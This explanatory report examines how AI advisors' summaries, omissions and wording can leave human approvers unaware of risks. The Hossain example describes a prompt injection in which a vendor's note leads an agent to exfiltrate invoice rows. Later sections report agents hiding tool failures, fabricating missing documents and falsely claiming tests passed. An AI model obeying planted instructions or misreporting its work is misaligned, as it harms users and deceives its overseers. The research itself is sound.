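# How AI advisors can leave human approvers unaware of the risks they approve

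## What an approver needs to know and how awareness is measured

In many workplaces, an AI system now prepares a decision and a person signs it. The approver is the person who must consent before the decision takes effect. The AI advisor is the system that prepares, summarizes or recommends what the approver signs, including a software agent that stops to ask permission before it acts. The signature is a safeguard that relies on the approver to notice and refuse bad proposals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. In their account, intervening takes enough understanding to recognize when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. A refuse button gives the approver most of the control, but it is harder to give them the understanding.

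In a hospital, the approver may be a doctor who enters a prescription, sees whether the software gives a warning, and confirms. In an intelligence agency, it could be a senior analyst who signs an assessment that a language model drafted from several hundred field reports, when the analyst had time to open perhaps ten. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a software agent. A user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and the recipient, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's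 rule.

What an approver can catch also depends on where in the process they give approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one of its low-level steps.

### The parts of risk awareness

An approver has risk awareness if they know what will happen when they sign, what could go wrong, how bad and how likely that is, and what nobody has checked. In the invoice example, "the raw rows leave the company" is a good answer to what will happen, while "report.csv goes to the auditor" is a poor one.

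This idea resembles situation awareness, an older concept from human-factors research. In 1995 Mica Endsley described it as having three levels: perception of information in one's surroundings, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will change next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and all 14 reviews referred to Endsley's definition. Her levels cover most of what an approver needs to know. Knowing what will happen takes perception (the file, the recipient) and comprehension (the file holds rows the user wanted kept back), and knowing what could go wrong takes projection. But none of the levels covers knowing what nobody has checked, because that concerns the evidence about the situation rather than the situation itself. Unlike a pilot, who reads the altimeter directly, an approver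 usually reads a summary that the AI advisor made and has to know something about the evidence it is based on. The monitor behind one of Hossain and colleagues' approval screens accounts for this by returning a separate verdict of "unknown" when it cannot trace an action's history, so that missing evidence is not treated as a sign that the action is safe.

Some critics argue that the three levels in Endsley's model oversimplify processes that overlap, and one called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". The objection probably matters less here than in a cockpit, since an approver faces one proposal at a time and a researcher can list the facts that bear on it, though the list can be long. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a person approving an agent's actions must judge each decision point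 as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. They doubt that current interfaces give people enough support to do this.

### One order from record to signature

In an invented case, an AI advisor reads the record of a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. It drafts an order for edoxaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), at 60 mg once a day. The kidneys remove part of the drug, so the dose depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast they filter the blood. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* gives 60 mg for a clearance of 51 to 95 mL per minute and 30 mg for 15 to 50.

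Her last result, 58, supports the draft, but it is eight months old. Two months after that test, her family doctor started her on a diuretic, which can alter kidney function. *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation* reports that European guidance recommends a kidney test every six months for patients over 75, so hers is overdue. *Non-valvular Atrial Fibrillation in CKD* describes worsening kidney function as common in patients like her, and if her clearance has dropped to 41, the order is for twice the right dose. The doctor can't simply halve the dose to be safe, because the same paper links too much of these drugs to bleeding and too little to stroke, so she needs a blood test.

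A fully aware doctor would therefore know that the patient will take 60 mg a day starting tonight, that she could bleed seriously if her kidney function has declined, and that nobody has measured it for eight months. This information can be lost at several points before the doctor signs.

Awareness can be lost when the advisor selects which facts reach the doctor (a step known as filtering). The advisor may pass on the 58 but omit the date and the diuretic. The doctor then sees a normal-looking number and has no reason to question it.

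The draft's wording can also hide a risk. Suppose it reads "most recent creatinine clearance 58 mL/min, adequate for standard dosing". Every word is true, but the line doesn't give the test's date, so an approver could assume it was done yesterday. A vaguer line such as "kidney function 58" would also hide which measure was used. Dosing rules for these drugs use creatinine clearance, but laboratories usually report a different estimate of filtration, and the two can put a patient in different dose bands.

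Next to the dose, the doctor might see a confidence display such as "dose match 97%". This figure measures confidence that 60 mg is the right dose for a clearance of 58, not that the patient's clearance is still 58. That is true even if the figure is well calibrated, meaning that matches scored at 97% are correct about 97 times in 100. Reasons can mislead in the same way. "60 mg because clearance exceeds 50" applies the correct rule to an outdated number, and a doctor who checks the reasoning will find it sound and may feel that they have checked the order.

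Finally, the screen may show everything, including the date, but the doctor may be on the thirtieth order of the evening and read only the name, the drug and the dose. Researchers therefore cannot work out what approvers knew from a record of what the screen displayed.

### Uninformed approvals, wrong approvals and accepted risks

Suppose the doctor signs without noticing the date, and a blood sample the next morning gives a clearance of 57. The order was right by luck, but the approval was still uninformed. Now suppose the doctor notices the date, judges a night without an anticoagulant to be the greater danger, books a blood test for the morning and signs. If the test gives a clearance of 41, the dose was too high, but the approval was informed because the doctor knowingly accepted that risk.

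Outcomes alone don't show whether an approver was unaware of a risk or knew about it and accepted it. An approver who was unaware needs better information, but one who knowingly took the risk may need a different policy, or may have been right to take it.

Both kinds occur among users of software agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on people's files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run everything without asking, which the paper describes as accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The users in the 80 cases knew more than those in the 31, but they knew only that they were accepting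 risk in general, not which particular deletion would follow.

The same user can skip a check deliberately in one situation and fail to notice the lapse in another, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said of not checking its output, "I know I am doing it", and called this a problem of discipline. Another said that when really busy they might not even realize they were doing it.

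### Counting approvals

Most measurement starts with approvers' decisions because they are easy to count. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that approvers accept, and the catch rate is one minus that share. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals that approvers accept. A study needs this third measure because an approver who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but also blocks all useful work.

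Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval interfaces and had them decide on six malicious and six harmless requests. Participants who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next action, approved 66 of 120 malicious requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (91.7%). Those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full chronological log approved fewer malicious requests (39, or 32.5%) but also slightly fewer harmless ones (105, or 87.5%). With only 20 people per interface, the exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain.

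A single accuracy score would obscure the tradeoff between approving malicious requests and refusing harmless ones, and it depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. Half of the requests in this study were malicious. If only 1 in 100 were, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be 99% accurate. Reviewers using the conventional prompt, if their error rates stayed the same, would approve 55 of the 100 malicious requests in a set of 10,000 and refuse 825 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 95% of their refusals would be of legitimate requests.

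Both rates also depend on a judgement of what counts as harmful. Hossain and colleagues fixed this in advance by writing the user's restriction into each scenario. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that added participants' own verdicts. Each participant dealt with 18 agent actions, 11 of which the task required and 7 of which overreached. Afterwards, participants reviewed the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This review catches unwanted actions that the researchers' labels might miss, but it can't identify refused actions that participants would have wanted, because it left those out.

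Neither rate measures awareness, because an approver can refuse a bad request out of general suspicion or approve a good one by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Moens and colleagues call it an error to use performance to measure awareness, because other factors affect whether awareness leads to good performance.

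### Asking what the approver knows

Awareness can instead be measured by asking approvers questions about the request. Hossain and colleagues scored participants' comprehension as well as their decisions. Comprehension accuracy was 57.1% with the conventional prompt and 76.7% with the log, but as a group, people with the log still approved about a third of the malicious requests. Comprehension questions can also draw attention to a fact the person had overlooked. If the order is still on the screen, asking "How old is the kidney result?" will prompt a doctor to check the date.

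Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) deals with part of this. The researcher freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, asks what is going on, what it means and what will happen next, and compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. For the anticoagulant order, the researcher would freeze the simulation just before the approver signs, and might ask how old the kidney result is, what happens to the patient if her clearance is below 50, and which facts behind the dose nobody has confirmed this year.

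SAGAT has the best record of the methods that Moens and colleagues compared. It detected an expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. A rival technique, which asks people questions while the task runs and the displays stay visible, did so 64% of the time. The evidence on whether freezes disturb the task is mixed, and writing good questions requires a detailed analysis of the job. Practice can also differ from the intended design. In a military command exercise that *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes, a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's screen at two predetermined times a day, and the exercise resumed once they had answered. Staff who expect questions can prepare for them, and Moens and colleagues list random timing among the protections against bias.

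Asking people to rate their own awareness is far easier but much less informative. Most of the studies in the meta-review found no significant correlation between the best-known self-rating scale and the probe methods. One explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. They also depend on results, because people whose task went well remember having been alert. The doctor whose patient had a clearance of 57 would probably report having understood the order perfectly well.

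For an experiment with programmers and a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is a person's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work, measured by ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight consists of observable actions that seek or weigh evidence beyond what the agent first presented, such as rereading the requirements or running an extra test. Effective oversight means that the evaluation found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. A doctor can feel thorough, and even open the laboratory page, without taking in the date at the top. Gaube and colleagues use "effective" more broadly, for oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight that is effective in the first sense may not be effective in the second, since catching planted errors protects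 few patients if the errors that occur in practice are of another kind.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The concept comes from aviation, where designers had added automated aids to cockpits to reduce human error. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, investigated whether the aids were creating new kinds of error. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, from commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

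*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students who had never had one. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. So warning approvers that an AI advisor makes mistakes may do little by itself, because these students already believed that their aid did. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events than students without it.

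The same pattern appears in prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students each prescribe for nine invented patients, whose lists each included one dangerous order. Without alerts, students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe drug instead, students missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe drug in 64.3%. They had access to a drug reference throughout and had been told to double-check against it. These were students, not practising doctors, but experience may not offer much protection. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and their case studies include air defence incidents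 in the US Army and Navy.

In the anticoagulant case, the doctor can make both errors with one signature. The doctor overlooks the old kidney test because no warning appeared, and orders double the correct dose because the draft recommended it. An alert for overdue tests would help with the omission. But if the alert fired wrongly for a patient whose result had come back the day before, a doctor who trusted it might withhold a drug the patient needed that night.

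## What the AI leaves out of its account

An approver who reads an AI advisor's summary can make the same omission error as Skitka's students, who missed problems when no prompt appeared. The full record is too long to read in the time available, so the advisor selects what goes into a short account. It may select by an explicit instruction ("list current drugs and latest results") or by a tendency acquired in training. The approver finds nothing alarming in the account and concludes that the record contains nothing alarming either. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how often the advisor mentions a hazard when there is one.

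### What silence is worth

Suppose that 5% of the orders a doctor reviews involve a particular hazard, such as an outdated kidney test, and that the advisor mentions the hazard with probability m when it is present. Suppose also that the advisor never reports a hazard that isn't there. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a hazard when the advisor has mentioned none:

P(hazard | silence) = 0.05 × (1 − m) / [0.05 × (1 − m) + 0.95]

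Out of 1,000 orders, 50 have the hazard. If the advisor flags 90% of hazards (m = 0.9), it catches 45, and 5 of the 955 unflagged orders are hazardous, or about 0.5%. If it flags only 30% (m = 0.3), it catches 15, and 35 of the 985 unflagged orders are hazardous, or about 3.6%. A doctor who believes m is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 therefore underestimates the risk of an unflagged order about sevenfold. At m = 0.3, the lack of a flag is also weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability of a hazard only from 5% to 3.6%.

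False alarms hardly change this. If the advisor also flagged one in ten of the harmless orders, the two figures would rise to about 0.6% and 3.9%. For a rare hazard, the risk when the advisor flags nothing is roughly the original risk times the advisor's miss rate, 1 − m. Small errors in estimating m can therefore matter even when the advisor is very good. Someone who believes m is 0.99 when it is 0.9 underestimates the risk tenfold, although the actual risk is only about 0.5%.

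Approvers can't easily learn m from experience. They see every hazard the advisor flags, but a missed hazard comes to light only if someone rechecks the record or the patient is harmed. In the example, a doctor whose advisor has m = 0.3 would see 15 useful warnings and might never hear of the 35 misses. An advisor's m can also vary by kind of hazard. It might report nearly every drug allergy but few overdue tests, and a doctor impressed by the allergy warnings may wrongly assume it is as thorough about the tests.

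### Omissions in patient summaries

When doctors check AI summaries of patient records, they complain about missing facts much more often than invented ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The physicians were testing a tool built into their hospital's record system before the hospital put it into use. Seventy-one comments were positive, 46 were about missing information, and 5 were about hallucinations or other errors. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it.

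The true gap between omissions and hallucinations is probably wider than 46 to 5, because missing information is harder to detect than hallucination, as Kahl and colleagues point out. A doctor who knows the patient may spot a false statement just by reading the summary, but to notice an omission, the doctor has to know what the summary should have contained. Kahl and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 450 clinical notes that found more omissions than hallucinations, at rates of 3.45% and 1.47%.

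The tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens (the units in which language models measure text), counting both input and output. Another 27 comments concerned such technical limits. One physician wrote that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Newer models accept far more text, which should largely solve that problem, but it would not have helped with the transplant tests, because the model had the relevant note and left the fact out. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the prompt was part of the problem. The tool used the same prompt for every department, although emergency physicians and family doctors need different facts about the same patient.

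### Findings that lose their limits

An advisor can also report a finding but leave out the conditions that limit it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. It counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it turned a result about the people studied into a claim about a whole category of people, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

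One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe", which was not in the trial's conclusion.

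Three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalized. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. An approver who adds "be accurate" to the prompt may therefore put more trust in a less reliable summary.

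These figures measure how often the scope of a claim changed, not how often a reader would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader conclusion, and leaving out a dose could count as one too. They did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem with expressions of doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences, which requires little cutting. When the models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the expressed certainty changed in 24 to 38% of cases. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiologist had written that chronic lung disease might explain extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and a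 model's paraphrase presented the disease as the explanation.

The changes also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters wherever an advisor works from text that another model has already condensed. Prompting the models to take more care reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. The percentages are approximate, because a language model judged which of two sentences sounded more certain, and people given the same question often disagreed with each other. But the model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did.

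Some caveats disappear before the advisor starts summarizing. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model tended to read a paper's main result as stronger when it had the abstract than when it had the discussion section. An advisor that can open only abstracts would therefore start with a more confident version of the research. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading models interpreted generic statements, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend. A model that takes such a statement to cover nearly all patients could restate it more strongly without omitting any warnings.

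### How caveats about Iraq's weapons disappeared

People also drop caveats when they summarize. The best-documented case is from 2002, when the British and US governments each published a paper on Iraq's weapons. In the secret assessments behind both papers, analysts had been more open about how little they knew. After the 2003 invasion, troops found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and official inquiries in both countries compared the secret assessments with the published papers.

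In Britain, the secret assessments came from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers. In March 2002 it described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy", and on 9 September it warned that "intelligence remains limited". The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, found that the public dossier of 24 September condensed the 9 September judgements, combining points and dropping caveats. The original assessment had examined scenarios in which Iraq might use such weapons. It reasonably took bad possibilities seriously because it was meant to help military planners prepare, but readers of the dossier wanted to know what weapons Iraq actually had.

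The warnings in the secret papers were in the main text, not in the key judgements on the front page. The Butler Review thought that experienced readers would have seen them and allowed for them, but the public had only the dossier. The dossier explained that the need to protect sources limited its detail. This may have made things worse, because readers could infer that the government had fuller and firmer intelligence than it could publish, and they would then have counted the missing material as evidence for the claims. The review called the dossier's lack of clear warnings a serious weakness, although it saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the intelligence.

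In the United States, the secret document was a National Intelligence Estimate. The public white paper followed three days later, partly to meet requests from Congress for an unclassified version. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two. The estimate's sentence on chemical weapons began "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" and then suggested at least 100 and possibly as much as 500 metric tons. The white paper left out the opening and put the stockpile at "a few hundred metric tons", with only the word "probably" to show doubt. It also left out a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

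Elsewhere, the white paper left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", so opinions became statements of fact. The intelligence officer in charge told the Senate committee's staff that he had recommended avoiding "we" purely for reasons of style, because the paper might appear without a named author and then nobody would know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that the contents were assessments. The committee concluded, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

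Restoring those caveats would have solved only part of the problem. The Senate committee found that the secret estimate had also failed to explain the uncertainties to policymakers, even those who could read it in full. The estimate stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", which the analysts believed but did not know. According to testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, every British assessment since the Butler Review has had a box on its front page setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

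### What changes when a model does the condensing

A language model summarizing a chart can drop a caveat much as the officials did. The claim still makes sense without the caveat, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A preference for brevity or a certain style is enough to cause this, even without any intent to mislead.

It is harder to find out why a model left something out than why a person did. The Senate committee's staff could ask the officer about the missing "we", and he could read them the note he had written at the time. If an approver asks a model why it omitted the date of a kidney test, the model will generate a plausible answer that may have nothing to do with the cause. The US estimate had also gone through several agencies, and one put its disagreement in a footnote. When a single model drafts a summary, nobody can object before the approver reads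 it. A model's omissions can also spread further, because every hospital that uses the same tool with the same prompt will tend to get the same ones.

In other ways, a model's account is easier to check. Testers can give the model the same chart hundreds of times, with and without an overdue test, and count how often its summary mentions the problem. This measures m directly, which nobody could have done with the officials who drafted the dossier. The approver can also usually open the full record, which the public could not do in 2002, but this helps only if the approver has time to read it and some reason to look.

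### Agents that report on their own work

When a software agent finishes a task, it usually writes a self-report of what it did. The surrounding software, not the agent, keeps a separate action log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich defined omission as the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%. They also measured recoverability, or how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. They scored this list against the log on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented actions. The average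 score was 0.20.

The one-in-eleven figure sounds worse than it is. The method matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even a perfect report of that length could cover only about 7% of the log. "Updated the import statements in every file" would count as mentioning one edit, even if the agent had made thirty. The measure also counts opening a file the same as deleting a folder. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so an unusually thin report is a weak sign that the work needs correcting.

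Agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they abandoned 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how closely the sequence of actions in each report matched the plan, then subtracted how closely it matched the log. The median difference across all sessions was zero, and when agents followed their plans exactly, reports tended to be closer to the log. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the reports resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55), and in the most divergent sessions they were generally closer to the plan than to the log. A developer who had approved the plan could then read the report as confirmation that the agent had carried it out. The comparison is coarse, since it uses only broad types of action and most reports make few claims, and it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the final result.

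Some reports were wrong about what had happened. One contained the claim "All tests pass", but the log showed no test run, only file reads and text searches. Another contained the false claim that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code. The false claim about tests is worse for an approver than an omission, because it presents unchecked work as checked.

The study can't show how common such claims are, because the measurement failed its validation. When simple matching rules couldn't settle whether the log supported a claim, a language model classified it. The researchers checked 99 of those claims by hand and agreed with the model on only 56% of them (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model classified 67% of the claims as supported, while the researchers classified only 36% that way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no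 conclusion from their overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, but they argue that its leniency could only have made the reports look more complete than they were.

Agents also leave out their own failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing or irrelevant. The instructions did not encourage the agents to hide this. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents gave an answer without disclosing the problem in an average of 62.5% of tasks, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In the earlier arithmetic, m for this hazard averaged 0.375. One agent searched for a dose of Xarelto, an anticoagulant like the one in the doctor's draft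 order, and recorded in its log that it had found none. It still gave a specific dose in its answer, with a plausible explanation.

When asked to download a document that did not exist, some agents went further and created a fake one, with no hint that it was synthetic, in 45% of tasks on average. GPT-5 always reported the problem instead in these tasks, which Guo and colleagues think is probably due to measures its developer took against deception. But it left the failure out of its report in 62.5% of the broken-tool tasks. Guo and colleagues call all of this deception, but their definition requires only that the report imply more success than the agent achieved, whatever the cause.

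Three models that often hid failures did so less when they no longer had to answer in a fixed format, with rates falling from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. An order form with a single box for the dose might also make an AI more likely to hide a failure, since it leaves no obvious place to report that the file would not open. Explicitly telling the same models not to guess and to report problems lowered the rates to 25–50%. All these rates measure how often agents hide a failure once it has happened, not how often they fail in ordinary work, where most files do open.

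### Whether omissions track risk

An advisor should be less likely to omit a fact the more that fact matters to the risk. A high omission rate is not a fault in itself, because every summary must leave things out and an approver who wanted everything could read the record instead.

A measure that counts every omitted item equally, like Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, can rate the less safe advisor higher. Suppose a chart contains 100 facts, four of which could change the doctor's decision. One advisor mentions ten facts, including all four. Another mentions thirty, but only one of the four. The doctor is much safer with the first advisor, but the measure would rate the second higher because it omits 70% of the chart rather than 90%.

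Smooth writing is a poor guide to whether a summary includes the important facts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five leading models on material that included news, science and European law. Raters scored the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, even though they were shorter relative to it. But the raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human ones.

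People are not always better at choosing what to include, however. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians gave the AI summary a higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it was better at including important information. One of the clinicians' summaries in those cases had a significant omission. An AI summary may leave the approver better informed than a hurried colleague's note would.

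The evidence on harm is also less alarming than the omission rates. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied AI summaries of 100 emergency visits. Kahl and colleagues report that 47% of those summaries left out clinically relevant information, but Williams and colleagues found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This suggests that most omissions were minor. It is weaker evidence about rare, serious omissions, because the average can stay low even if one omission in a hundred is dangerous.

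How much an omission matters also depends on what the approver is about to sign. The date of the 78-year-old woman's kidney test would be a minor detail in a referral for a skin rash, but a doctor approving her anticoagulant order needs it to judge whether the dose is safe. An advisor that summarizes her chart without knowing about the order can't reliably tell that it should include the date. Hospitals could test for this by planting hazards of different severity in sample charts, asking the advisor to summarize each chart for a particular decision, and counting how often it reports each hazard. If it reported 98% of serious allergies but only 30% of overdue kidney tests, the doctor would know to open the laboratory page before signing.

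## How wording changes the risk the approver sees

An advisor that leaves nothing out can still affect the decision through its wording. Framing is the choice of words, reference point or format used to present a given set of facts. "Ten in 100 patients die in this operation" and "90 in 100 survive it" report the same result, but people, even experts, respond to them differently. The classic demonstration is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, whose subjects included physicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites it as one of three studies in which physicians were more likely to choose surgery when shown survival rates rather than mortality rates.

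Similarly, an advisor can choose whether to state a change in risk in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of a stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and raises the yearly risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The advisor could write that the drug "halves the risk of stroke and causes one extra bleed per 100 patients". It could also write that the drug "doubles the risk of serious bleeding and prevents one stroke per 100 patients". Both statements are true, but the first makes the drug sound much better because it gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms.

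Readers who are told that 90% of patients survive can work out that 10% die, but they can't work out the absolute increase in risk from "doubles the risk" alone. It could mean one extra bleed per 100 patients or one per 10,000. Stating a relative risk without the starting risk therefore both frames the risk and leaves out information needed to judge its size.

### Advice that repeats the frame of the question

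An AI advisor's advice can depend on how the approver words the decision. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a good financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each scenario at four levels of probability.

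The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Only 42 comparisons (0.6%) were direct reversals between yes and no. In 1,301, the model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording, and in 681 it said yes under gain wording and was uncertain under loss wording. These two shifts towards caution made up 92% of the changes. They still matter to an approver, who can accept a "no" without thinking further, whereas "uncertain" leaves the question open.

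Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the variation in answers was due to chance. They ran three of the models repeatedly on 32 scenarios reworded to sound more conversational. Runs disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% when it was opposite.

An approver usually consults an advisor to get a view other than their own. If a model's answer reflects the worry in their question, that worry looks to them like an independent opinion. The models' behaviour may still be defensible, because a user who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried, and a human advisor might reasonably respond to that.

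Stating both probabilities removed most of the effect. When the prompt gave a 60% chance that the action would lead to a good outcome and a 40% chance that it would not, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as run-to-run variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the wording helped less, lowering the rate to 22.8%. This suggests that software should add the missing figure before the model sees the question. Zhang and colleagues caution that consistent advice can still be bad, and most of their scenarios had no correct answer. They tested the remedy only on models, so it may not work as well for a doctor who reads both figures.

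Real advisors usually have more than one sentence of information, and extra facts might make the wording matter less. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using scenarios such as a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. The models chose between saving a third of them for certain and a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. Seven cards gave further details on matters such as cost, timing and reliability, and the limit on how many a model could open before choosing was zero, two, three or four.

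With no cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. Cards narrowed the gap in 17 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, but only two of the 18 gaps were reliably below 10 points, the threshold the researchers set. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four. The reductions may overstate the benefit of information. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

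Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones. When they had opened two or more, there was no clear difference. This doesn't show that reading more reduced the effect of the wording, because the students decided how many cards to open, and the loss-worded scenarios always came last and covered different topics.

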